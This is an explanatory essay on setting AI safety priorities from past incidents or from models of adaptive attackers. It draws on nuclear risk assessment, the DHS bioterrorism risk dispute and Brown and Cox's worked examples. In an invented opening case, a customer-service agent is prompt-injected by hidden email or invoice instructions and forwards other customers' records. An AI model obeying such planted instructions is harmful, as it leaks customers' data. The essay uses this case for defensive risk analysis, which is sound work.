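# Should AI safety priorities follow observed incidents or models of adaptive attackers?

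## What does it mean to set safety priorities by past incidents or by a model of the attacker?

An organisation that runs an AI system usually has more safety problems than money to fix them, so it has to set priorities. It can set them by past incidents, which means counting the harms that have already happened, estimating the damage, and fixing the problems that did the most damage first. It can also set them by a model of the attacker, which means describing who might attack the system, what they want and what they could do, then defending the route they would probably take.

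Take a company whose AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, answers customers' emails and adjusts their accounts. Over the past year the company logged 300 billing errors and no thefts of customer data. Its engineers know, though, that an outsider could send the agent an email with hidden instructions to forward other customers' records, a method that security researchers call prompt injection. The company can pay for one fix this year, either a checker for the bills or a barrier against the theft. (The company and its figures, here and below, are invented.)

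An incident is an event in which a system in use caused harm or nearly did, so each wrong bill is an incident. Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents are counted. If the agent handled 600,000 customer sessions, it made one error per 2,000 sessions. If business doubles next year, the agent will make 600 errors at the same rate, even though it has not become less reliable.

The other approach starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and with what means and aims. The company's threat model might describe a criminal with no inside access who works by email and wants records to sell. Security engineers have standard methods for writing threat models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names two, STRIDE and PASTA, that break an attacker's behaviour into steps an analyst can assess. A threat model need not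 include an adaptive adversary, who observes the defences and chooses the attack accordingly. A criminal who sends the same email to ten thousand companies is not adaptive, because he has not studied any of them.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Both approaches are ways of estimating risk, and most of the argument between them uses a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* gets a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

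R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, … N

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later gave an example line from such a list: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01 per cent, causing $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental harm and embarrassment.

People often shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. Suppose a company sends 300 wrong bills a year and each costs $200 to correct, for a total of $60,000. Suppose also that a data theft would cost $3 million and has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. Multiplying the two also gives $60,000 a year. But a small firm could absorb the wrong bills indefinitely and go bankrupt from one theft, and that difference is lost in the multiplication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compares an accident that kills one person every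 year with an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, but the public tolerates the large accident less.

Any list of scenarios may omit the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by adding an "other" category for everything the analysts have not thought of, and giving it a probability too. Nothing in this category has happened yet, or it would already be listed separately. They proposed weighing that evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives. This produces a number that others can dispute, but it doesn't show what to build against the unknown scenario.

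### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers had to estimate risks without past accidents to count well before anyone had to do so for AI. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was, but none of the roughly 50 commercial plants then running had accidentally released a significant amount of radioactivity. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who proposed to calculate the failure probabilities of chains of components and combine them into an overall figure.

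The result was the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA estimates risk by listing scenarios and giving each a probability and a consequence. The main tool for finding scenarios in this assessment was the event tree, a branching diagram of successive events with a probability on each branch.

A small event tree shows how it works. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in every 1,000 years of reactor operation, and the emergency cooling system fails one time in 100 when needed. The tree starts at the broken pipe and splits in two.

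- On the upper branch the emergency cooling works. The probability is 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099 a year, and the core survives.
- On the lower branch it fails. The probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001 a year, and the core melts.

The estimate that a core melts by this route once in 100,000 reactor-years came from records of pipes and pumps, and did not require anyone to observe a melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's teaching example follows a pipe break through four systems (electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity, containment), which gives sixteen possible sequences. About half of them can be ruled out immediately, because the other systems can't run without power. Across all the accidents it analysed, the study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

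Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If the breaking pipe also severs the cable to the cooling pumps, the pumps fail every time, and the melt comes once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100,000. Rasmussen's team searched hard for such shared causes. A saboteur is also a shared cause, and can choose which systems fail together. The team could find "no convincing way" to estimate the probability of sabotage against any target, so it largely gave up on the problem and did not fully cover it.

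Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock's short history of the study, *The Reactor Safety Study*, describes an outside review that praised the methodology but criticized some of the calculations and a summary that played down their uncertainty. The commission disowned the summary. In 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error led to an accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Though this is only one example, I think it suggests that the study's list of scenarios was more useful than its numbers, which were given too much confidence.

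Classical PRA is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. It assumes that analysts can specify most of the ways a system might fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this is a poor assumption for language models, which work in open-ended settings, reach their outputs by opaque steps and can fail in ways that hide the error.

### A formula for attacks

For deliberate attacks, analysts in homeland security commonly use a three-part version of risk, the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write it as:

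Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A), the threat, is the probability that someone attempts a particular attack. P(S|A), the vulnerability, is the probability that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it. C, the consequence, is the loss from a successful attack. The company's 2 per cent chance of data theft might come from a 10 per cent chance that a criminal tries in a given year and a 20 per cent chance that the attempt works. Multiplying that 2 per cent by the $3 million loss gives the $60,000.

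The engineers can learn something about P(S|A) by attacking their own agent (red-teaming), and the lawyers and accountants can make a fair guess at C. P(A) depends on what a stranger decides to do. Ezell and colleagues report wide agreement that it is the hardest of the three to estimate, and the ranking depends on it. If P(A) is 1 per cent, the expected loss from theft falls to $6,000, a tenth of the loss from wrong bills. If P(A) is 50 per cent, it rises to $300,000, five times the loss from wrong bills.

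The terms also depend on each other. A visible defence lowers P(S|A). An attacker who notices it may give up, which lowers P(A) too, or may switch to another attack on the list, which raises P(A) for that attack.

### Stationarity

Anyone who predicts next year's count from last year's assumes that the process behind the events will stay the same. This assumption, called stationarity, works well enough for many harms. For example, according to accident figures that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collected, falls killed 19,800 Americans in 1967 and 19,900 in 1968.

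Valves are similar in that estimating their chance of sticking does not change it. That chance depends on things like heat, wear and maintenance. Reactors had not run long enough to supply failure rates for most of their parts, so Rasmussen's team borrowed rates from other industries, including fossil-fuel power stations and chemical works, where most of the equipment does similar work in similar conditions. The borrowed rates were rough, often uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100.

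Floods satisfy stationarity only roughly. If a river has reached 35 feet above its normal level, an engineer can plot past floods by height and extend the curve to estimate how often it will reach 40. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study allows this as long as the physical conditions stay constant, but warns against extending the curve to 50 feet or using it to estimate the chance of a 40-foot flood a thousand years from now. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that climate change had already undermined the assumption for water planning in general. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is dropping it from its new atlas of extreme rainfall. But even as rainfall patterns change, rain does not get heavier over a town because its levees are weak.

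Suppose a burglar has read the alarm company's brochure, which says that the standard package covers the doors and the ground-floor windows. Ten years of police records show burglars coming in by the doors. The records are accurate, but they are a bad guide to how this burglar will enter a house with the alarm, because he has brought a ladder to reach the upstairs windows. The records may still be a good guide to other things, such as the number of burglaries in the town each year or the habits of thieves who walk down a street trying every handle.

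Past incident rates can stop predicting future ones even without an attacker. Rasmussen's team refused to multiply its risk per plant by the 1,000 reactors then expected in 2000, because later reactors would differ from the ones it had studied. Similarly, if a company replaces the language model inside its agent every few months, the agent's past billing errors may not predict its future ones.

### Three questions that people run together

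People arguing about incidents and attackers tend to mix up three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

How well past counts predict future counts depends on whether the underlying rate stays the same (stationarity) and whether the count is matched to the people or activity exposed to the risk. In 1967 the average American's chance of dying in a fall was about one in 10,000. For people of 65 and over it was about 7.5 in 10,000, and for everyone younger about 0.3, so the average described neither group. The company's rate of one error in 2,000 sessions might likewise be far too low for customers with complicated accounts and far too high for the rest.

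Kaplan and Garrick thought expert judgement had to replace counts that do not exist. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they defined by comparison with a lottery. Calling an event 0.632 probable means being as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed set numbered 1 to 1,000. They held that the less data there is, the more one needs probability. Kaplan preferred to combine the two, treating the frequency as real but unknown and assigning probabilities to its possible values. The company could then say that thefts might happen anywhere from once in 10 years to once in 500, and show how likely it thinks each part of that range is.

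The dispute in US homeland security was mostly about this second question, since attacks were too rare for counting them to guide priorities. The disagreement was sharpest over a government assessment of bioterrorism. Ezell and colleagues, who defended the use of expert probabilities, granted that experts find it very difficult to give absolute probabilities and do better at comparisons, such as whether a bomb that scatters hospital radioactive material is more likely than a home-made nuclear device. They also recalled a US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When one of the people who wrote it asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

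Ezell and colleagues saw this as a reason to use numbers, which would have exposed the disagreement. It seems to me an equally good reason to doubt that the experts knew enough to give numbers. Their critics also objected that the adversary watches the defences and adapts, so any estimate goes out of date. Ezell and colleagues replied that every probability is conditional on present knowledge and that analysts can revise it after each new defence, but they admitted that it is next to impossible to tell whether the adversary has noticed the defence.

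Neither a count of incidents nor an attack probability shows where the company's next dollar would do the most good, because both measure the size of a problem rather than how much spending would reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick argue that before paying for a safer design, one should ask what else the money could do, perhaps for road safety or drinking water.

Suppose each of the company's fixes costs $40,000. A checker that catches 90 per cent of wrong bills saves $54,000 a year, and a barrier that halves the success rate of email attacks saves $30,000 in expected losses. The checker is the better buy, although the two risks were the same size. The result reverses if the wrong bills have dozens of unrelated causes and the checker catches one in ten, while the barrier cuts the success rate from 20 per cent to 2. The checker then saves $6,000 and the barrier $54,000. But if the criminal responds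 to the barrier by hiding the instructions in an uploaded invoice, the barrier may save almost nothing, even though every test of the email route shows it working.

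## How did homeland security analysts come to disagree about terrorism risk?

In April 2004 the White House ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government decide which research, vaccines and preparations to fund. DHS hired Battelle Memorial Institute, which finished the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006.

Battelle used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to rank the threats because there had been too few past attacks to rank them by counting. In August 2006 Richard Denning of Battelle told a review committee, in slides that DHS (2008) later released, that PRA was particularly valuable for rare events with large consequences, where conventional statistics had too little data. He called extending PRA from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

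The assessment covered 28 agents, 27 natural pathogens and one anthrax strain engineered to resist several drugs. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes how the assessment worked. Battelle built an event tree with 17 stages. In the tree, attackers decide how often to try, then pick one of eight kinds of target, an agent, and a way to acquire, grow, dry and transport it. The authorities may catch them at several stages. Each complete path through the tree is one scenario, and the agent with the largest tree had 192,928 scenarios.

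Groups of experts agreed on a probability for each branch and a range around it. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges. For each set, it multiplied the probability of each path through the tree by the deaths at the end of that path, then added up the results for each agent. The main product was a ranking of agents by risk.

This event tree treated terrorists' choice of pathogen as a matter of chance, the way a reactor's event tree treats whether a pump starts.

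### The council's verdict

DHS had asked for the review. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, appointed a committee under Gregory Parnell, a systems engineer at West Point. In its interim report in early 2007, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete". A year later, it sent DHS a draft of its final report, recommending against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

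The dispute centres on a sentence from that draft, which DHS (2008) quoted in a technical review. The committee wrote that, for problems this complex, the likelihood of each choice the attacker might make "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It kept this requirement in the published version, in slightly different words, but softened its position on experts. In the draft it had called the exclusive use of experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions "inappropriate", while in the final text it wrote that such probabilities "must be tempered by" a thorough understanding of how the analysts arrived at them.

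The committee objected that if scientists discovered an agent was far more lethal than they had thought, Battelle would update the number of deaths but leave the probability that terrorists choose that agent where the experts had put it. That probability would also stay the same if the United States stockpiled a vaccine and the terrorists read about it.

In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee offered three models that calculate the attacker's choice.

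- Parnell's decision tree keeps most of Battelle's event tree, but at each point where the terrorist has a choice, the model picks the branch with the highest expected damage. Chance still governs things outside the terrorist's control, such as whether the police intercept a shipment.
- Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, and two colleagues proposed an optimisation in three steps. The defender makes investments too large to hide, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender limits the damage with whatever the investments have paid for.
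- David Banks, a statistician at Duke University, and a colleague proposed a game-theory model that treats the losses as uncertain. The computer draws many possible tables of losses, solves the game for each, and counts how often each defence comes out best.

Brown's version can be written in one line. If *d* is the defence, *a* the attack and *m* the response afterwards, the defender looks for:

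min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

If the attacker can divide his effort among several attacks, the calculation gives the best proportion for each. These proportions replace the experts' probabilities.

The committee did not think any one of the models was necessarily an adequate solution. It also recommended red-teaming, in which people play the terrorists, as a cheap way to find what planners have overlooked, but noted that red teams find vulnerabilities and do not directly show which defence to buy.

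The committee also objected that DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 and reported only the resulting shares. It imagined a cheap household alarm for biological agents that, together with sheltering and quarantine, cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. None of the reported numbers would change. DHS answered that its White House customers had wanted relative risks, and that it could easily leave out the division. Shares are enough for choosing between an anthrax vaccine and a plague vaccine, but not for deciding whether the next million dollars should go to biodefence at all.

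Expressing risks as shares of the total also determined how much one mathematical mistake mattered. Battelle had a formula for the number of attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, the right answer is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 attacks, but Battelle's formula gave 1.25. DHS admitted the error but said it didn't affect the results, because it cancelled out when every risk was divided by the total.

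### Does multiplying small probabilities hide a large risk?

Five members of the committee took the argument to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They argued that Battelle's method would have led analysts to dismiss the risk of the September 11, 2001 attacks. Experts would have assigned a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using planes as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number.

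An invented example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that in early 2001 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of a major al-Qaeda attack in the United States within a year. If an attack came, they saw a 5 per cent chance that the target would be the World Trade Center and a 2 per cent chance that the weapon would be hijacked planes. The probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. If the attack would kill 3,000 people, the expected loss is 0.3 deaths a year, which does look negligible.

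But that is the risk of one narrow scenario. If the other combinations of target and weapon would kill as many people, the expected loss from all the scenarios together is 0.1 × 3,000, or 300 deaths a year. Dividing the attack into finer scenarios makes each one less probable but doesn't change the total. Which scenarios to add up depends on the defence being assessed. Reinforced cockpit doors protect every target against hijacked planes, so they address 0.1 × 0.02 × 3,000, or 6 expected deaths a year, while catching the plotters addresses all 300.

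By the committee's own account, a typical scenario in Battelle's assessment had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, but Battelle summed the scenarios for each agent before ranking the agents. So the 9/11 analogy doesn't show that Battelle's arithmetic hid a large risk.

The probabilities could still have been badly wrong. A group that has chosen to attack skyscrapers has a particular reason to want airliners, so the chance that it would use planes might have been 50 per cent instead of 2. The expected loss from that scenario would then be 7.5 deaths a year, 25 times as high. An event tree can include this link between target and weapon, because each probability may depend on earlier branches, but only if the experts think of the link.

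Parnell and colleagues also pointed out that the terrorists did not assign probabilities to their own choices. But the probabilities in an event tree describe the analyst's uncertainty, and an analyst who hasn't seen the plan is uncertain even if al-Qaeda has firmly decided what to do. A decision model would not have removed that uncertainty, because it can only select from attacks that somebody has listed.

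### The department's reply

DHS agreed with many of the committee's suggestions but rejected its main conclusion, saying the experts had already allowed for the attackers' intelligence. Before giving their probabilities, intelligence analysts had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, including what damage they might expect to do. At a meeting in February 2007, one of the committee's own members, Stephen Pollock, had defended the idea that an analyst could express all of this as a single number.

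How much weight this deserves depends on who the experts were, and the accounts differ. DHS described them as intelligence analysts. The committee understood from the documentation that most worked for Battelle. In the 2008 talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, Banks said that the judgements came largely from in-house staff or from CREATE, a terrorism-risk centre at the University of Southern California. Even if the experts thought hard about al-Qaeda's aims, they did so only once, with the defences of that time in mind. The committee's test of the more lethal agent therefore still applies unless someone asks the experts again.

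DHS also criticized the alternative models, Parnell's and Brown's, for assuming that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. Biological attacks have many steps with unintuitive effects, and even the US government could not always predict the results after a decade of building models. DHS argued that giving terrorists this knowledge in a model turns it into worst-case planning. Analysts would need to know how much damage terrorists *believe* each choice would do, and nobody had that information.

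The committee had partly conceded this, calling Brown's model "very conservative" and adding that good managers protect against the worst. It also argued that if terrorists have a goal other than maximizing deaths, the defender can only do better than the model predicts.

Finally, DHS complained that the committee had barely mentioned a second, simpler analysis in the 2006 report. This analysis scored the agents on several criteria and confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking. If the figure refers to agents, about six or seven of the 28 came out differently, which could matter a good deal when deciding which vaccines to buy. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same project produced both rankings and they could share the same mistakes about what terrorists want.

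### The poll of experts

DHS also sought outside support. It commissioned a literature review from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, the director of CREATE, and had seven specialists in risk and decision analysis polled. Ezell and von Winterfeldt reported the results in a letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences dated 21 May 2008.

Five of the seven (John Garrick, Ralph Keeney, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, Robin Keller and Henry Willis) agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. Garrick co-wrote the three-question definition of risk. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to supplement it with other methods, not replace it.

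The poll's main limitation, acknowledged in the letter, was that the specialists did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so they answered a question about PRA and event trees in general. The poll was a fair response to the draft, which had called PRA "as used in" the assessment the wrong framework. It is a much weaker response to the published report, in which the committee recommended other models "in addition to using event trees". By then Bier and Haimes were closer to the committee's position than to defending event trees alone.

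Everyone involved had a stake in the dispute. DHS paid for the literature review, and according to Banks, von Winterfeldt's centre had supplied some of the disputed judgements. On the other side, Parnell, Brown and Banks had each helped invent one of the three models that their committee recommended.

### When the attacker's choice becomes a decision

Parnell developed his alternative further with two West Point colleagues in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010). In their model, the defender invests, the attacker chooses, and the defender responds, while events such as detection depend on chance. They demonstrated the model with made-up data, so the results can't show which real pathogens the 2006 assessment had misplaced. The results do show why a ranking can change once a model treats the attacker's choice as a decision.

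Here is a smaller invented case. Terrorists have three agents to choose from, and experts have estimated how likely they are to pick each.

| Agent | Deaths if used | Chance that terrorists choose it | Expected deaths per attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| B | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| C | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |

Agent A has the highest expected deaths, followed by C and then B. The government can afford one vaccine, which would cut deaths from the agent it targets by 90 per cent. The vaccine for A would save an average of 720 lives per attack and the vaccine for B would save 225, so the government buys the one for A.

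If the terrorists instead choose the agent that kills the most people, they use B, which moves from the bottom of the list to the top, and the expected loss rises from 1,650 deaths to 5,000. The vaccine for A then saves no lives. The vaccine for B saves 1,000 lives, rather than the 4,500 it would save if the terrorists kept using B, because they switch to C.

DHS's objection applies to this example too. Suppose the terrorists wrongly believe that A is the deadliest, or can make only A. A government that followed the decision model would have bought the vaccine for B, so an attack with A would kill 1,000 people. That is better than the 4,000 deaths the government had prepared for, as the committee said, but the vaccine for A would have kept the toll to 100, provided the terrorists stuck with A. Following the decision model protects against the most capable opponent, but may waste money if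 the real one is less capable.

Banks described a case where this choice had come up in practice. In 2002 the US government was considering what to do about a possible smallpox attack, and analysts at the Food and Drug Administration compared four defences, from stockpiling vaccine to inoculating almost everyone. Two experts, where possible, estimated each uncertain cost, and a computer drew 100 sets of costs from their estimates. One set looked like this, in billions of dollars:

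| Defence | No attack | Minor attack | Major attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockpile vaccine | 1.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Stockpile and improve disease surveillance | 2.7 | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| Also inoculate first responders | 2.7 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| Inoculate nearly everyone | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

A planner who wants the least bad worst case looks at the last column and inoculates nearly everyone. Under that rule, mass inoculation was the best choice in 39 of the 100 draws, more often than any other defence. A planner who wants to minimise expected loss also needs the probability of an attack. Banks assumed it was 5 per cent if the government only stockpiled vaccine, 4 per cent if it also improved surveillance or inoculated first responders, and 1 per cent if it inoculated nearly everyone. With those probabilities, stockpiling alone had the lowest expected loss in 99 of the 100 draws.

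Banks then raised the chance of an attack under stockpiling to 30 per cent, and raised the other probabilities too. Stockpiling came out best only 15 times, and inoculating first responders came out best 40 times. No intelligence analyst had supplied either set of probabilities. Homeland security analysts could now model an attacker who responded to the defence, but the decision still depended on probabilities they had to guess.

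Ezell and colleagues took a similar position in 2010, arguing that analysts can go on using attack probabilities if they revise them after each new defence. In their literature review, Ezell and von Winterfeldt had given the example of equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, which would discourage terrorists from using the missiles. An earlier study had used decision trees to include that effect. They saw event trees as a way to build a baseline, with game theory and other methods alongside. However, Steven Bennett, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had an interest to defend because he had managed the bioterrorism assessment for DHS.

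The two sides had come to agree that analysts should use several methods, but they still disagreed about whether a reasoning opponent makes a difference in principle. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had written that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning a probability on defences against terrorists and conditioning one on defences against natural hazards or machine failures. In *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called this belief dangerously misleading because an attacker may act on information that the analyst lacks.

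### What became of the method

DHS kept the assessment and changed parts of it. When the council's report came out in September 2008, the second edition already covered indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It also had a better way of calculating relative risk, which Pollock had helped DHS develop. DHS said it had planned and budgeted for work in fiscal year 2009 on decision analysis of the attacker's choice. DHS (2008) promised to adopt all of the council's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which left DHS to decide which qualified. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in the 2008 edition affected their criticism.

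Some of the promised work began. DHS funded a prototype that would add decision analysis to PRA for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, according to inknowvation (2009), a directory of research awards to small businesses. The project description repeats the committee's complaint that existing tools "do not model intelligent adversaries".

In 2010 another National Research Council committee reviewed risk analysis across DHS. It thought well of the department's methods for natural disasters, but found none of its other methods yet adequate to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested. That criticism applies to decision trees as well as event trees, since a model of an intelligent attacker also needs testing, and bioterrorist attacks are too rare to test it against.

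Later researchers worked on a compromise. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes a method in which the defender chooses the best action but the attacker need not. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's decisions, and these depend on what the defender has done. This meets the committee's demand that the attacker respond to defences and answers DHS's objection to assuming that he always finds the worst attack, though experts still have to supply the probabilities. Event trees also remained in use. In *Application of Event Tree Analysis to Explosive Terrorism Risk*, Hawkins, Zeleznik and colleagues (2017) called them an established approach and used them to break down bomb attacks by target, type of explosive and the chance of stopping the bomb on the way.

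## Why can a record of past attacks mislead a defender?

Brown and Cox warned against treating terrorists like failing machines and used a few small invented examples to support the warning. Most of the examples concern probabilities that experts supply, but the last concerns a record of past attacks.

### An attacker who reads the ranking

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the ranking. He assumes that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two would probably fail, so he picks the third. The two attacks the experts thought most likely won't happen, because the experts ranked them at the top.

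A less confident attacker might use the same ranking in the opposite way, trying the attack the defender's experts think most likely to succeed because he doesn't know which would work and trusts their judgment. Their prediction would then come true whichever attack they ranked first, so Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would be as accurate as the experts.

The experts could have done identical work in both cases. Whether they turn out to be right depends on how the attacker chooses, which the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula does not include.

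The formula also leaves out the attacker's patience. Suppose that a bombing's chance of success changes every day with the guards' rota, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. (These figures are invented, as Brown and Cox describe the case in general terms.) An attacker who strikes on the first day the chance reaches 50 per cent will wait two days on average and succeed 75 per cent of the time. One who holds out for 90 per cent will wait ten days on average and succeed 95 per cent of the time. Both face the same building and guards, so a record of attacks by impatient people would understate what a patient attacker could do.

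Keeping the ranking secret would stop attackers from reacting to it. It would not stop an attacker from doing his own research.

### An attacker who does his own research

In Brown and Cox's next example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, such as attacks on two different port cities. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so he picks plan B.

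Given these figures, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put everything into protecting port B. The expected toll is then 0.6 × 100,000, or 60,000 deaths, compared with 0.6 × 200,000, or 120,000, under a split defence.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, perhaps by a rehearsal, but can't test A. There is a 60 per cent chance he learns that B will work and goes ahead. There is a 40 per cent chance he learns that it will fail, in which case he tries A, which works 30 per cent of the time. A successful attack therefore hits port B with probability 0.6 and port A with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Compared with having no defences:

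- Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives.
- Splitting the defence saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.12 × 800,000), or 576,000 lives.

A defender who concentrated on B would lose 36,000 more people on average, even though 60 per cent was the right probability for anyone who had not tested B. The attacker had tested it, so he knew whether it would work before he chose.

The attacker's research matters only if it could change his choice between A and B. Suppose the tests are weak, so that he revises B's chance to either 80 or 40 per cent, and A's to either 35 or 25. Even at the lowest estimate for B and the highest for A, he still prefers B, by 40 per cent to 35. The defender should then concentrate on B after all.

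Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans fully and prefers A if both would work. He attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, and otherwise gives up. They conclude that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, since it is the only one in which there may be no attack. This case has the fewest expected attempts but not the fewest expected deaths, because every attempt succeeds. Without defences, the expected toll is 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can learn nothing.

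### Choosing a defence without knowing the odds

The probability of an attack on A is therefore 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can test. (One sentence in the paper has 1 instead of 0, but the worked cases give these three.) A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can test can't tell which probability is right. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set, and recommend a robust decision, the choice whose worst result across the set is least bad.

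The simplest version keeps the original success rates of 30 and 60 per cent and supposes that the attacker might choose either plan. The expected deaths are:

| Defence | If he attacks A | If he attacks B | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

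Defending both lightly is not the best choice against either attack, but it has by far the lowest worst case. The order stays the same if the calculation includes what the attacker learns from his tests, with worst expected tolls across the three cases of 612,000, 342,000 and 144,000.

If the attacker can learn nothing, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more deaths than concentrating it on B. If he can test B, splitting saves 36,000 lives. A defender who considers only these two possibilities and wants the fewest deaths on average should split only if the chance that the attacker can test B is above 62.5 per cent. If the two possibilities are instead that the attacker can learn nothing or can test both plans, splitting saves 198,000 lives in the second case, and the threshold falls to about 23 per cent. A robust decision doesn't require estimates of these chances, but someone still has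 to decide which cases it should cover.

Brown and Cox would put more of the money into resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover after damage. For the power grid, they say the important question is whether losing a substation would cause a blackout like the accidental one in the northeastern United States in 2003. A grid that can survive such a loss also protects against storms and accidents, so the case for building it depends less on how likely an attack is thought to be.

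### When the totals point the wrong way

In Brown and Cox's last example, a defender has records of about 2,100 past attacks of two types and can improve the defences against only one type. Some of the attackers were well-trained (elite) and the rest were ordinary, but only the attackers know this, so the defender sees only the bottom row of the table.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
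| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

B works better than A for both elite and ordinary attackers, yet in the bottom row A looks four times as likely to succeed. The totals reverse the result because elite attackers carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 A attacks but only 11 of the 1,011 B attacks. A's 46 per cent therefore mostly reflects the skill of elite attackers, and B's 11 per cent mostly that of ordinary ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

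Suppose the defender blocks A completely and everyone switches to B. Based on the bottom row, about 11 per cent of the 2,111 attacks should now succeed, or 230 instead of the previous 615. But if each group keeps its own success rate for B, elite attackers succeed 919 times and ordinary ones 110 times, which raises the total to 1,029.

Brown and Cox conclude that a defender cannot use data on threats and vulnerabilities to predict how a new defence will change the risk. The example alone supports a narrower conclusion, because its record leaves out who carried out each attack. A defender who had recorded this would have seen that B was the weaker point. The same paradox can arise without an adversary. If doctors give the stronger of two drugs to their sickest patients, that drug may look worse in the totals, and researchers correct for this by comparing patients who are equally ill.

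Correcting for it is harder with attackers. The defender has to know which column to add to the record, and training is only one of many things that might matter. Attackers may also differ in money or inside knowledge, and they have good reason to hide all of this.

Even the full table doesn't show why elite attackers tried B only 11 times if it works nine times in ten for them, and Brown and Cox don't explain it. Perhaps A does more damage, or perhaps the attackers waited to use B until a day when a guard was missing. If they waited, B would not work nine times in ten for the next thousand elite attackers, and blocking A might be a good idea after all. With only 11 attacks, the true success rate could also be as low as about 60 per cent. Splitting the data by type of attacker correctly describes the past, but predicting what a new defence would do also requires some idea of why the attackers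 chose as they did.

### Where to put the money

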